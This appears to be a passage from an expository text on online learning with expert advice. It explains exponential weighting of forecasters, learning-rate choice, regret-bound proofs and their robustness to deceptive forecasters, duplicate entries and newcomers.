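The choice between excluding a suspect and weighting it depends on how often suspicion is mistaken and how much a deceiver can cost before its weight falls. Let q be the probability that the suspect is honest. Suppose that losing an honest forecaster adds g to the aggregator's loss in each of the remaining T rounds, and that keeping a deceiver adds h in total. Excluding the suspect has the lower expected cost if

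(1 − q)h > qgT, or equivalently q < h/(h + gT).

If h = 5, g = 0.01 and 100 rounds remain, exclusion is better unless the suspect is more than 83 per cent likely to be honest. With 1,000 rounds remaining, this threshold falls to 33 per cent. A longer game favours weighting because the loss from wrongly excluding an honest forecaster keeps growing, whereas a weighted average limits the loss a deceiver can add.

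The calculation also gives every round equal importance. If one forecast determines whether a town evacuates before a flood, a deceiver's influence in that round may do more harm than permanently losing several honest forecasters, so fairly weak evidence may justify exclusion.

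## Weighting every forecaster by an exponential of past performance

Exponential weighting keeps every forecaster in the pool and cuts a forecaster's weight by the same percentage for each unit of loss, whatever caused the loss. The aggregator therefore doesn't have to decide which forecasters are suspect. If it excluded suspects instead, it would have to make that decision, often from a short record.

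### The algorithm

The aggregator first chooses a learning rate η and gives each forecaster a weight of 1. It then repeats these steps in every round:

1. Collect the forecasts p₁, …, pₘ.
2. Predict their weighted average, (w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ).
3. Observe the outcome and calculate each forecaster's loss.
4. Multiply each forecaster's weight by exp(−η × loss).

A perfect forecast leaves a forecaster's weight unchanged, and any other forecast reduces it. Since the prediction depends only on each forecaster's share of the total weight, a forecaster gains influence by losing a smaller fraction of its weight than the others do.

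The losses add up in the exponent, so after n rounds forecaster i has weight exp(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is its cumulative loss. The aggregator therefore needs to store only one number per forecaster, and the order of the losses doesn't affect the weight.

The table applies the algorithm to the four-round game from the first section, with absolute loss and η = 1.

| Round | Outcome | A | B | A's share of the weight | Weighted average | Loss |
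|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 57% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In round 1, A loses 0.1 and B loses 0.4. Their weights become exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 and exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.670, which gives A 57 per cent of the total weight. Over the four rounds the aggregator loses 1.20, compared with 1.25 for the midpoint and 0.8 for A.

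That saving is small, but it grows if A and B keep repeating these four rounds. A's share approaches 100 per cent and the aggregator's regret levels off at about 0.8, whereas the midpoint's regret would reach 112.5 after 1,000 rounds.

Schurz writes the weights as exp(η × success), where a forecaster's success after n rounds is n − Lᵢ. This gives the same shares, because

exp(η(n − Lᵢ)) = exp(ηn) × exp(−ηLᵢ),

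and the factor exp(ηn) is the same for everyone, so it cancels when the aggregator divides by the total weight. Suppose two forecasters have lost 2 and 5 after ten rounds, and η = 0.1. Their weights are 0.82 and 0.61 in the first form and 2.23 and 1.65 in the second. In both cases the better forecaster has 57 per cent.

His lecture notes use a third version, exp(η(L − Lᵢ)), where L is the aggregator's own cumulative loss. The shares are again the same, but the weights are easier to interpret. A forecaster's weight is above 1 if its record is better than the aggregator's and below 1 if it is worse. A newcomer that is assigned the aggregator's loss for the rounds it missed starts with a weight of 1.

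### What the learning rate does

If one forecaster's total loss is 10 units lower than another's, its weight is exp(10η) times as large. At η = 0.07 this factor is about 2, so in a pool of two the forecaster with the lower loss has 67 per cent of the weight. At η = 0.5 the factor is about 148, and that forecaster has 99.3 per cent.

Only the difference between the totals counts. Losses of 0 and 10 produce the same ratio as losses of 300 and 310.

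At η = 0, the weights never change and the aggregator always predicts the ordinary average of the forecasts. When η is large, even a small lead gives the forecaster with the lowest cumulative loss nearly all the weight, so the method behaves like imitate-the-best except when forecasters are tied.

The starting weights don't have to be equal. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, describe them as a "prior" over the options and recommend giving more weight to those that seem likely to do best. At η = 0.0745, a forecaster who starts with nine times another's weight effectively has a lead of 29.5 units of loss, which the other can overcome only by predicting better for a long time.

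### The two deceivers again

Imitate-the-best lost every round against two extreme deceivers, A and B, who erred whenever they were the favourite. Under weighting there is no single favourite, so suppose that the forecaster with the larger weight errs and the other is right. If the weights are equal, A errs. The game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the aggregator uses

η = √(8 ln 2 / 1000) ≈ 0.0745.

The outcomes and forecasts are the same as in the earlier table.

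| Round | Outcome | A (share) | B (share) | Weighted average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 (48.1%) | 1 (51.9%) | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 (48.1%) | 0 (51.9%) | 0.481 | 0.519 |

In round 1 the weights are equal, so the aggregator predicts 0.5. A's error multiplies its weight by exp(−0.0745) ≈ 0.928, which leaves B with 51.9 per cent of the total weight. B then errs in round 2, which makes the weights equal again.

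The aggregator's loss alternates between 0.5 and about 0.519 for the rest of the game. Its total loss after 1,000 rounds is 509.3, while A and B have lost 500 each. Its regret is therefore 9.3, compared with 500 for imitate-the-best.

Deceivers lose most of their leverage under exponential weights because a small change in a forecaster's record causes only a small change in reliance. A lead of one unit moves 1.9 per cent of the weight from one forecaster to the other, whereas under imitate-the-best it moves all of it.

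When a deceiver errs, its cumulative loss rises by 1, but the aggregator's rises only by the deceiver's share of the weight. In every two rounds, A and B each lose 1 and the aggregator loses 1.019, while imitate-the-best loses 2. Schurz describes the same effect in his simulations, where the weighted method ends up predicting the average of the deceivers' forecasts when their success rates oscillate.

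A deceiver can do more damage with a larger share, but to gain one it must first forecast better than the others. To raise its share from 50 to 90 per cent at this learning rate, B would have to lose 29.5 units less than A. The aggregator benefits from B's good forecasts in the meantime, but a deceiver that builds up its share before it starts deceiving has a stronger attack than the one in the table.

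Under squared loss the aggregator does even better. A and B announce only 0 or 1, so they still lose 500 each, but the aggregator loses 0.25 and 0.269 in alternate rounds, for a total of 259 and a regret of about −241. The average of the two deceivers is a reasonable forecast, even though neither is worth following alone, because one of them is right in every round.

Adding more deceivers makes imitate-the-best worse, but not the weighted average. If there are ten deceivers, and in each round the one with the largest weight errs, then each deceiver loses 100 over 1,000 rounds and imitate-the-best loses 1,000. The weighted average, with η = √(8 ln 10 / 1000) ≈ 0.136, loses about 106, because the forecaster who errs never has much more than a tenth of the weight.

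The method also works on the earlier pool of two deceivers and an honest forecaster, C, who loses 0.3 in every round. Each forecaster has a cumulative loss of 300 after 1,000 rounds. With η = √(8 ln 3 / 1000) ≈ 0.094, the weighted average loses about 305, compared with 720 for imitate-the-best. The avoidance method lost slightly less, 301.4, but it needed a threshold that suited these deceivers.

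### Choosing the learning rate

A low learning rate protects against deceivers who keep overtaking each other, but it is slower to shift weight to a forecaster who really is better. The table compares the two-deceiver game with a game in which one forecaster is always right and the other is always wrong.

| η | Regret with two deceivers, 1,000 rounds | Regret with one forecaster always right, 1,000 rounds |
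|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 69.6 |
| 0.0745 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 61.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 246.7 | 0.5 |

For small η, the regret in the first game is approximately ηn/8. In the second game it is approximately (ln 2)/η, provided that the game is long enough for the better forecaster to take nearly all the weight. The two are equal when η = √(8 ln 2 / n), which is where 0.0745 comes from. For m forecasters the formula is

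η = √(8 ln m / n).

These are only two games, and it takes a proof to show that this choice also limits regret in every other game.

An aggregator that doesn't know n in advance can use the number of rounds so far in the formula. Schurz sets η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)) after n rounds, so the learning rate falls as the game goes on. With two forecasters, it is 0.71 after ten rounds and 0.074 after 1,000. A lead of 5 units therefore gives a weight ratio of 35 after ten rounds and 1.45 after 1,000. This is reasonable because a lead of 5 units is much stronger evidence over 10 rounds than over 1,000.

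When the learning rate η changes over time, the aggregator has to recalculate every weight from the cumulative losses using the current η, instead of updating each weight by multiplying the old one.

An aggregator that expects someone in the pool to do very well can use a higher rate. Freund and Schapire give a formula based on an upper limit for the best forecaster's cumulative loss. For two forecasters it gives η ≈ 0.04 if the limit is 1,000 and η ≈ 0.23 if the limit is 20. (They minimise a different bound, so their formula doesn't reproduce 0.0745.)

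Such optimism is risky when the pool may contain deceivers. In the two-deceiver game, where the best forecaster loses 500, using 0.23 would raise the aggregator's regret from 9.3 to about 29.

### Why the method needs no labels

The update in step 4 uses only a forecaster's loss, so the aggregator doesn't need to determine why a forecaster did badly. Suppose a liar, an incompetent forecaster and an unlucky expert have each lost 20 units more than the leader. At η = 0.1, all three have exp(−2), or about 14 per cent, of the leader's weight.

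*No-Regret Learning Supports Voters' Competence* (Spelda, Stritecky and Symons, 2023) proposes using this property to rank politicians and other opinion leaders by their predictions. The paper distinguishes people who interpret the evidence well, people who are unintentionally unreliable, deceivers who change once they have gained trust, and people who spread disinformation throughout. It requires an evaluation method that never depends on assigning anyone to one of these categories, and exponential weights meet this requirement.

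The method also doesn't depend on secrecy. In Freund and Schapire's model, an adversary may choose the losses after seeing how the aggregator has distributed its weight. For example, their result holds in a repeated game such as rock, paper, scissors, even against an opponent who knows the algorithm completely. The model therefore covers a deceiver who can calculate its own weight before each forecast. By contrast, the avoidance method becomes easier to evade when deceivers know its threshold.

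Weighting forecasters only by past performance treats an unlucky expert and a liar with the same record alike, although the expert is likely to do better in future. An aggregator with outside evidence about who is lying can use it to set the starting weights. For example, it can start the analyst who secretly sells the shares he recommends at 0.1 instead of 1, which is equivalent to a handicap of 31 units at η = 0.0745. Starting him at 0 would exclude him permanently.

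Wrongly suspecting an honest forecaster does less harm under weighting than under exclusion. The honest forecaster that the avoidance method labelled a deceiver had made only three more errors than expected. At η = 0.0745, three extra errors reduce its weight relative to the others by 20 per cent, so it keeps most of its influence while it builds a better record.

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) also note in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* that, in their version of the method, no single error can eliminate a forecaster, and later updates can reverse a shift of weight in the wrong direction. Spelda and colleagues note that a forecaster whose predictions improve regains influence on the average.

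However, a forecaster can be slow to regain lost weight. Predicting well isn't enough if everyone else does too, because the weights depend on differences in cumulative loss. At η = 0.0745, a forecaster whose cumulative loss is 100 higher than the leader's has about 1/1,700 of the leader's weight. If it then loses 0.2 less than the leader in every round, it needs 500 rounds to catch up.

Littlestone and Warmuth propose a variant for situations where the best forecaster changes from time to time. It stops reducing a weight once it falls below a set fraction of the total. If that fraction is 1 per cent and there are two forecasters, the weaker one has to make up only about 62 units at this learning rate, however long its losing streak was. The drawback is that the aggregator permanently gives about 1 per cent of its weight to a forecaster who may never improve.

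### Where the method came from

Several researchers developed the method between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. Littlestone and Warmuth, who first published their algorithm in 1989, started from the older Halving Algorithm. It takes a majority vote and permanently removes every forecaster who makes a mistake. If one forecaster is perfect, each mistake by the majority removes at least half of the remaining forecasters, so the majority in a pool of 1,000 can make at most nine mistakes.

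If no forecaster is perfect, the Halving Algorithm eventually eliminates them all. In the two-deceiver game, it would remove A after round 1 and B after round 2. Littlestone and Warmuth instead multiply a forecaster's weight by a fixed number β between 0 and 1 after each error. For yes-or-no forecasts, this is the same as exponential weighting with β = exp(−η), so η = 0.0745 corresponds to β = 0.928. They also analyse a version that predicts the weighted average, for forecasts and outcomes anywhere between 0 and 1.

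Littlestone and Warmuth prove their bounds for a worst-case sequence of outcomes, without assuming that any probability distribution generated it. This later made the method suitable for Schurz's worlds of clairvoyants and deceivers, although Littlestone and Warmuth were interested in combining learning algorithms. A typical use was to run several copies of one algorithm with different settings when nobody knew which was best.

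The computer scientist Vladimir Vovk extended the idea from votes to other kinds of decisions. In *Aggregating strategies* (1990), he constructed a strategy whose total loss is not much greater than that of any strategy in a given pool, whatever happens. The Weighted Majority Algorithm and Bayesian updating are special cases of it. He later noted that the name "prediction with expert advice" is too narrow, since the theory also covers methods for combining investment strategies.

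*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) returned to yes-or-no outcomes. It compared a randomised method's expected number of mistakes with the number made by the best forecaster, again without assumptions about how the outcomes arise.

Freund and Schapire removed forecasts from the problem. Their example is a gambler who bets a fixed sum on every horse race and divides it among his friends according to how well they have been doing. Their algorithm, Hedge, needs only the loss of each option, and they describe it as a direct generalisation of Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm. When the options are forecasters and the loss is convex, Hedge predicts the weighted average of their forecasts. They also adapted its update to create AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one.

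### The match with Bayesian updating

In Bayesian updating, each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. After an observation, a Bayesian multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Exponential weighting does exactly this if the loss is logarithmic and η = 1.

The logarithmic loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Each update then multiplies the weight by

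exp(−1 × (−ln q)) = q.

Suppose A gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, B gives 40 per cent, and it rains. Their weights become 0.8 and 0.4, or two thirds and one third of the total. The next day A says 50 per cent, B says 90 per cent, and it stays dry. A gave the outcome a probability of 0.5 and B gave it 0.1, so the weights become 0.4 and 0.04. A now has 91 per cent of the total. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities for "A's forecasts are right" and "B's forecasts are right" would now give the first a probability of 91 per cent too.

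This special case is older than the general method. Vovk attributes a Bayesian scheme for merging forecasts to a 1988 paper by DeSantis, Markowsky and Wegman. Researchers at Royal Holloway write that the scheme had been known "for ages" to work well for one loss function, and that good methods for many others came later.

The Bayesian interpretation assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, but the regret guarantee does not. This assumption fails in a pool of deceivers, where no forecaster's probabilities describe the world reliably.

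Logarithmic loss also has no upper limit, unlike the losses in the prediction game. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens has an infinite loss, and their weight stays at 0 from then on. Schurz calls this feature "rather unnatural". When losses are at most 1, no single round can multiply a weight by less than exp(−η).

A Bayesian interpretation is also possible for yes-or-no forecasts under absolute loss. Suppose someone believes that exactly one forecaster in the pool is informative and errs independently with probability ε in each round, while the others are no better than coin flips. Every error then multiplies a forecaster's probability of being the informative one by ε/(1 − ε), relative to a correct forecast. These are exponential weights with

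η = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

An assumed error rate of 20 per cent gives η = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the aggregator averaged the two deceivers' forecasts with these weights, its loss would alternate between 0.5 and 0.8, and its regret after 1,000 rounds would be 150. The η that limits regret to 9.3 corresponds to an assumed error rate of 48 per cent. Treating each forecast as only slightly better evidence than a coin flip protects against deceivers, because a forecaster then needs a long run of better results to earn most of the weight.

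## The regret bound and how it depends on the number of forecasters

The learning rate √(8 ln m / n) came from balancing two particular games, but it also limits regret in every other game. For m forecasters, n rounds and any convex loss between 0 and 1, the regret of exponential weights at that rate is at most

√(n ln m / 2).

With ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, the regret bound is 34 units, or 0.034 per round. Ortner states the theorem and refers readers to Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook for the proof, which uses little more than logarithms and one lemma.

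### The proof

The proof tracks the forecasters' total weight. If the aggregator loses a lot, this total must fall a lot. But it can never fall below the weight of the best forecaster, so the aggregator's loss cannot be much larger than the best forecaster's.

All weights start at 1, so the total starts at m. Let W be the total after n rounds, L the aggregator's cumulative loss and L* the lowest cumulative loss in the pool. The best forecaster has weight exp(−ηL*) and every other weight is positive, so

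W ≥ exp(−ηL*).

The proof also needs an upper limit on W. Take any round, and let sᵢ be forecaster i's share of the weight before it and ℓᵢ its loss in it. The update multiplies each weight by exp(−ηℓᵢ), which multiplies the total by

s₁ exp(−ηℓ₁) + … + sₘ exp(−ηℓₘ).

Hoeffding's lemma limits this sum. If all the losses lie between 0 and 1 and their weighted average is a = s₁ℓ₁ + … + sₘℓₘ, the sum is at most

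exp(−ηa + η²/8).

The term η²/8 allows for the spread of the losses around their average. In round 1 of the two-deceiver game, with η = 0.0745, A's weight falls from 1 to 0.928 and B's stays at 1, so the total falls from 2 to 1.928, a factor of 0.9641. The average loss is 0.5, and the lemma's limit on this factor is also 0.9641 to four decimal places. The lemma is almost exact here because the weight is split equally between a loss of 1 and a loss of 0, which is the widest possible spread.

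The proof of the lemma uses the fact that the curve exp(−ηx) bends upwards, so between x = 0 and x = 1 it lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, 1 − x + x exp(−η). Replacing each term of the sum by the line gives a total of at most 1 − a + a exp(−η). The logarithm of this expression, φ(η), has value 0 and slope −a at η = 0. Its second derivative always has the form q(1 − q), with q between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1/4. Therefore φ(η) is at most −aη + η²/8.

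Convexity then brings in the aggregator. Its prediction is the weighted average of the forecasts, so its loss ℓ in the round is at most a. The round therefore multiplies the total weight by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8). Multiplying over all n rounds gives

W ≤ m exp(−ηL + η²n/8).

The two limits on W together imply

exp(−ηL*) ≤ m exp(−ηL + η²n/8).

Taking logarithms, dividing by η and rearranging leaves the bound on regret:

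L − L* ≤ (ln m)/η + ηn/8.

As η rises, the first term falls and the second grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln m / n). Each term is then √(n ln m / 8), so their sum is √(n ln m / 2).

For two forecasters and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 18.6. The actual regret at this learning rate was 9.3 in the two-deceiver game and 9.6 in the game with one forecaster who was always right. In the first game, A and B finish with equal weights, so the total weight is twice the best forecaster's, and the first step of the proof overestimates the regret by (ln 2)/η = 9.3 units. In the second game, that step adds almost no error, but the better forecaster soon has nearly all the weight, and from then on the lemma allows for much more spread than there is.

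The proof requires a convex loss with values between 0 and 1, and an aggregator that forms its average after seeing the forecasts. It assumes nothing about how the forecasts or outcomes arise. The shares sᵢ behave like probabilities in the algebra, but nothing has to be random. Because the lemma holds for every combination of shares and losses, the regret bound holds even if a deceiver knows the learning rate, calculates everyone's weight and times its errors accordingly. The bound also holds if an opponent chooses the outcome last.

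The straight-line step alone gives another useful bound. The total weight then falls in each round by a factor of at most exp(−(1 − exp(−η))ℓ), which leads to

L ≤ (ηL* + ln m) / (1 − exp(−η)).

Freund and Schapire's learning rate comes from this bound, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds. If the best of ten forecasters has a total loss of 20, η = 0.39 keeps regret to about 11, even over a million rounds. But to choose η, the aggregator has to guess that loss beforehand.

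### When nobody knows how long the game will last

An aggregator that doesn't know n can use η = √(8 ln m / t) in round t. For this falling rate, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook gives a regret of at most

√(2n ln m) + √(ln m / 8).

The first term is twice the bound for a known n. Dividing by n gives the regret per round,

√2 × √(ln m / n) + (1/√8) × √(ln m) / n.

Since 1/n is at most 1/√n, the second term is at most (1/√8) × √(ln m / n). The whole expression is therefore at most (√2 + 1/√8) × √(ln m / n), and √2 + 1/√8 ≈ 1.77, which is how Schurz gets the constant in his version of the theorem. For ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, his formula gives 0.085 per round. Most of the difference from 0.034 comes from not knowing n. The rest comes from merging the two terms, without which the figure would be 0.068.

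A slightly different argument shows that the same learning rates do better than this. Define the soft minimum of the cumulative losses as −(1/η) times the logarithm of the average of exp(−ηLᵢ). It starts at 0 and always lies between the lowest cumulative loss and the ordinary average of them all. The proof above shows that the aggregator's loss in a round is at most the rise in the soft minimum plus η/8. Lowering η between rounds moves the soft minimum up, towards the ordinary average, and these extra rises only help the aggregator. Adding up the rounds gives

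regret ≤ (ln m)/ηₙ + (η₁ + … + ηₙ)/8,

where ηₜ is the rate in round t. For the falling rate this is at most 1.06 × √(n ln m), or 0.051 per round in the example.

A cruder solution is to guess that the game will last one round, then two more, then four more, and so on, resetting the weights to be equal each time the game outlasts the guess. This also gives a bound proportional to √(n ln m), with a constant of 2.41. But each reset erases the forecasters' records, including those of any the aggregator has already caught deceiving.

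### Why no method can do much better in general

Suppose every outcome is the toss of a fair coin, and each forecaster announces 0 or 1 by tossing a coin of its own. Whatever the aggregator predicts, its expected absolute loss is 0.5 per round, or n/2 over the game. Each forecaster also expects to lose n/2. But their totals vary by luck, with a standard deviation of √n/2, and in a large pool the luckiest forecaster finishes about √(2 ln m) standard deviations below the average. Its expected lead over the aggregator is therefore about

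√(2 ln m) × √n/2 = √(n ln m / 2),

which is the bound itself, constant included. If average regret over all these random games is that high, at least one particular game must have regret that high.

The luckiest coin-tosser's lead over the aggregator is close to the bound only in large pools. After 1,000 rounds, the luckiest of ten coin-tossers is about 24 units ahead, compared with a bound of 34. With a million coin-tossers, the lead is about 77 units and the bound is about 83.

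The regret in this example comes from luck, not deception, because no method can predict which coin-tosser will do best. Deceivers can make the aggregator's regret this large but no larger, so the same guarantee holds for a pool that may contain them as for a pool of honest guessers.

Games in practice are often easier than the worst case. Ortner discusses pools of forecasters whose losses are drawn from the same distribution in every round, independently of earlier rounds. In these games, the regret of imitate-the-best stays below a constant however long the game lasts, and many algorithms with good worst-case bounds do worse. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that match imitate-the-best in such games and keep the √(n ln m) guarantee in adversarial ones. Some methods adapt the learning rate to the losses so far, and Ortner reports that a version of this approach is optimal for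 a range of problems between the random and adversarial extremes.

### Squared and logarithmic loss

The coin-tossing argument uses absolute loss. Under squared loss the aggregator can do much better, because averaging forecasts that disagree reduces the loss by more than the proof so far accounts for.

For predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, exp(−η(p − e)²) is a concave function of p as long as η is at most 1/2. This means that its value at the average forecast is at least the average of its values at the individual forecasts. That average is the factor by which the round multiplies the total weight, so the round multiplies the total by at most exp(−ηℓ), without the extra η²/8. The second term of the bound disappears, and at η = 1/2

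regret ≤ (ln m)/η = 2 ln m.

For ten forecasters the limit is 4.6 units, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or a million. The aggregator doesn't need to know n or lower its learning rate over time. Vovk's aggregating strategy replaces the weighted average with a slightly different prediction, which allows η = 2 and cuts the limit to (ln m)/2, or 1.2 units for ten forecasters.

This gives an aggregator a second reason to prefer squared loss, which also rewards honest probabilities. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg calls losses that allow such a bound "mixable". They include squared and logarithmic loss but not absolute loss. He adds that for any loss function there are games in which every method has a regret of at least some constant times ln m, so improvements can only lower the constant.

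Logarithmic loss is unbounded, so Hoeffding's lemma doesn't apply, but the regret bound has an even shorter proof. At η = 1, a forecaster's weight is the product of the probabilities it gave to the outcomes that occurred. The product of the aggregator's own probabilities is the average of these weights, which is at least 1/m times the largest weight. Taking logarithms gives a regret of at most ln m.

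In the earlier rain example, A gave the two outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.4. B gave them 0.4 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.04. The average of these products is 0.22. The aggregator gave the outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.367, which also multiply to 0.22. Its loss is −ln 0.22 = 1.51, compared with 0.92 for A. The regret is 0.60, which is below the bound for two forecasters, ln 2 = 0.69.

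The same proof covers an infinite pool of forecasters when their starting weights are unequal. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that if forecaster i starts with a fraction wᵢ of the weight, the aggregator's regret against i is at most −ln wᵢ on every sequence of outcomes. Suppose the first forecaster on an endless list starts with half the weight, the second with a quarter, and so on. Regret is then at most about 6.9 against the tenth forecaster and about 69 against the hundredth. The bound is finite for each forecaster but grows without limit along the list.

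Sterkenburg's example is a pool of every prediction rule a computer could carry out. The aggregator's regret against each rule is at most a constant, but no computer could run the aggregator. If one could, another program could compute its predictions and always produce the outcome to which the aggregator gave the lower probability. That sequence would be computable, so the pool would contain a rule that predicted it perfectly. The aggregator's loss would still grow without limit, which contradicts the bound on its regret.

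### Other ways of setting the weights

Simple weighting, Schurz's method of weighting forecasters by their lead over the aggregator, is also a no-regret rule. With m forecasters and n rounds, its regret per round is at most √(m/n). For ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, the limit for exponential weights with a known n is about a third of that.

The proof of the √(m/n) bound shows why it depends so much on the size of the pool. Let Rᵢ be the aggregator's regret against forecaster i, counted as 0 if negative. The proof bounds the sum of the squares of all the Rᵢ. In each round, the change in this sum has two parts. The first is proportional to the aggregator's loss minus the weighted average of the forecasters' losses, and is never positive because the loss is convex. The second is at most 1 per forecaster, so the sum grows by at most m per round and cannot exceed mn after n rounds. The largest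 single regret is therefore at most √(mn), or √(m/n) per round. Each extra forecaster raises this limit, even if it never has much weight.

Raising each lead to a power before calculating the shares weakens this dependence. Sterkenburg quotes Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi as recommending the power 2 ln m − 1, which is 3.6 for ten forecasters. If only two of the ten are ahead of the aggregator, by 15 and 5 units, simple weighting gives them 75 and 25 per cent of the weight. With a power of 3.6, they get 98 and 2 per cent.

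The table gives the upper bound on regret per round after 1,000 rounds for different numbers of forecasters. Losses never exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

| Weights | Limit on regret per round | 10 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | 1,000,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the aggregator | √(m/n) | 0.10 | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| Lead to the power 2 ln m − 1 | √(e(2 ln m − 1)/n) | 0.099 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
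| Exponential, n unknown | 1.77√(ln m / n) | 0.085 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Exponential, n known | √(ln m / (2n)) | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.083 |

These guarantees are for the worst case. A method with a worse guarantee can still do better in a particular game, as simple weighting did in simulations of regular sequences.

Weighting forecasters in proportion to their success rates, which Schurz calls Franklin's rule, has no such guarantee for any pool size. In the earlier example, two forecasters had steady success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, and the weaker one kept 40 per cent of the weight. If both always err in the same direction, the rule loses 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22 per round. Its regret grows by 0.12 every round and reaches 120 units after 1,000 rounds. In the same game, exponential weights with η = 0.0745 have a regret of about 9 units, nearly all of it from the first few hundred rounds.

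The rule fails because the ratio of success rates stays at 3 to 2 however much evidence accumulates. Exponential weights depend instead on the difference between cumulative losses, which grows by 0.3 every round, so the weaker forecaster's share shrinks towards zero.

### Duplicate forecasters

Because the bound grows with the logarithm of m, a much larger pool adds little to the bound per round over a long game. Over 1,000 rounds, going from ten forecasters to a million raises the bound on regret per round from 0.034 to 0.083. To keep it at 0.05, the aggregator needs 461 rounds with ten forecasters and 2,764 with a million.

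The bound's dependence on the number of forecasters matters when one person can enter the pool many times. Suppose a deceiver registers 999,999 copies of itself alongside a single honest forecaster who is always right, and all the copies err in every round. The copies start with almost all the weight. At η = 0.33, the rate for a million forecasters and 1,000 rounds, each round multiplies their combined weight by 0.72, so the honest forecaster outweighs them all after 42 rounds. The aggregator loses about 42 units over the 1,000 rounds, while an unweighted average would lose nearly 1,000.

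Copies of a forecaster raise the guaranteed limit on regret per round more when there are fewer rounds. Over 50 rounds, the limit is 0.15 for ten forecasters and 0.37 for a million.

Copies of a good forecaster, by contrast, reduce the bound. If c forecasters share the best record, the total weight can't fall below c × exp(−ηL*), and ln(m/c) replaces ln m in the proof. A pool of a million forecasters in which half tie for the best record therefore has the same guarantee as a pool of two. The bound depends on the share of the starting weight that belongs to forecasters who do well, and the number of bad forecasters matters only because it reduces that share.

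An aggregator that knows which entries belong together can prevent the dilution by giving each organisation the same starting weight and dividing it among that organisation's entries. The two sides in the example would then start with half the weight each, and the regret bound would be close to the one for two forecasters. This requires reliable information about identities, which the algorithm does not otherwise need.

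### Newcomers, new names and missed rounds

Schurz credits a newcomer with the aggregator's own past loss, a rule that comes from a 2009 paper by Chernov and Vovk. He considers the rule fair because the rounds before the newcomer arrived may have been much harder or easier than those after.

The rule also fits into the proof. Suppose the newcomer had been in the pool from the start and had always announced the same forecast as the aggregator. Adding a forecast equal to the average doesn't change the average, so the aggregator would have made the same predictions, and the newcomer would have the same loss as the aggregator. The theorem applies to this imaginary pool, with m equal to the number of forecasters who have ever joined.

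Regret against the newcomer is zero for the rounds before it joined, so the bound for the whole game limits how much more the aggregator can lose than the newcomer in the rounds they share. This guarantee is weak for forecasters that join late. If an eleventh forecaster joins for the last 100 of 1,000 rounds, the limit is 34.6 units, or an average of 0.35 per shared round.

Giving newcomers credit for past rounds gives a deceiver a reason to return under a new name. If its cumulative loss is 100 units higher than the aggregator's and η = 0.136, it has about a millionth of the weight of a forecaster whose record equals the aggregator's. Returning as a newcomer would give it the same weight as that forecaster. Excluding a deceiver by label fails completely in this situation, because the label stays with the old name.

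Under exponential weights, each forecaster who returns under a new name adds one to m. Suppose one of ten forecasters does this in every round after the first. After 1,000 rounds the pool has seen 1,009 names, and the guaranteed limit on regret per round is 0.059 instead of 0.034. If the aggregator set its learning rate for ten forecasters, the limit is 0.068. With a million names and the same learning rate, it would be at most 0.12.

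The aggregator can treat missed rounds in the same way. *Sleeping Experts*, a set of slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, calls a forecaster who skips a round "sleeping". The aggregator averages the forecasts it has received and assigns the loss of that average to each sleeping forecaster. The slides trace this approach to a 1997 paper by Freund and colleagues.

A forecaster therefore can't improve its standing by answering only easy questions. Suppose it answers the 200 easiest of 1,000 questions and loses 0.05 on each, while the aggregator loses 0.05 on each of those and 0.3 on each of the other 800. The forecaster's average loss is 0.05 over the questions it answered, compared with the aggregator's 0.25 over all 1,000. When the forecaster is assigned the aggregator's loss on every question it skips, both have a total loss of 250.

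Some algorithms add new forecasters on purpose. *MetaCURL* (Moreno, Brégère and colleagues, 2024) studies control problems in which the environment can change without warning, such as managing the electricity demand of water heaters. Its method starts new copies of a learning algorithm in every episode and combines all the active copies by a weighted average. If the environment changes, the newest copies have learned nothing from the old conditions, and the average can shift towards them. The main drawback is computing time, because the number of copies to update keeps growing.

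Because the regret bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of forecasters, the method can also compete with sequences that switch between forecasters as different ones become best. With ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ ways to follow one forecaster at a time and switch exactly five times. Treating each of these sequences as a forecaster gives a regret bound of 0.15 per round against the best sequence. Schurz describes a "fixed share" variant of exponential weights that achieves a guarantee of this kind for the original ten forecasters, without a separate weight for every sequence.

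### Pools that grow without limit

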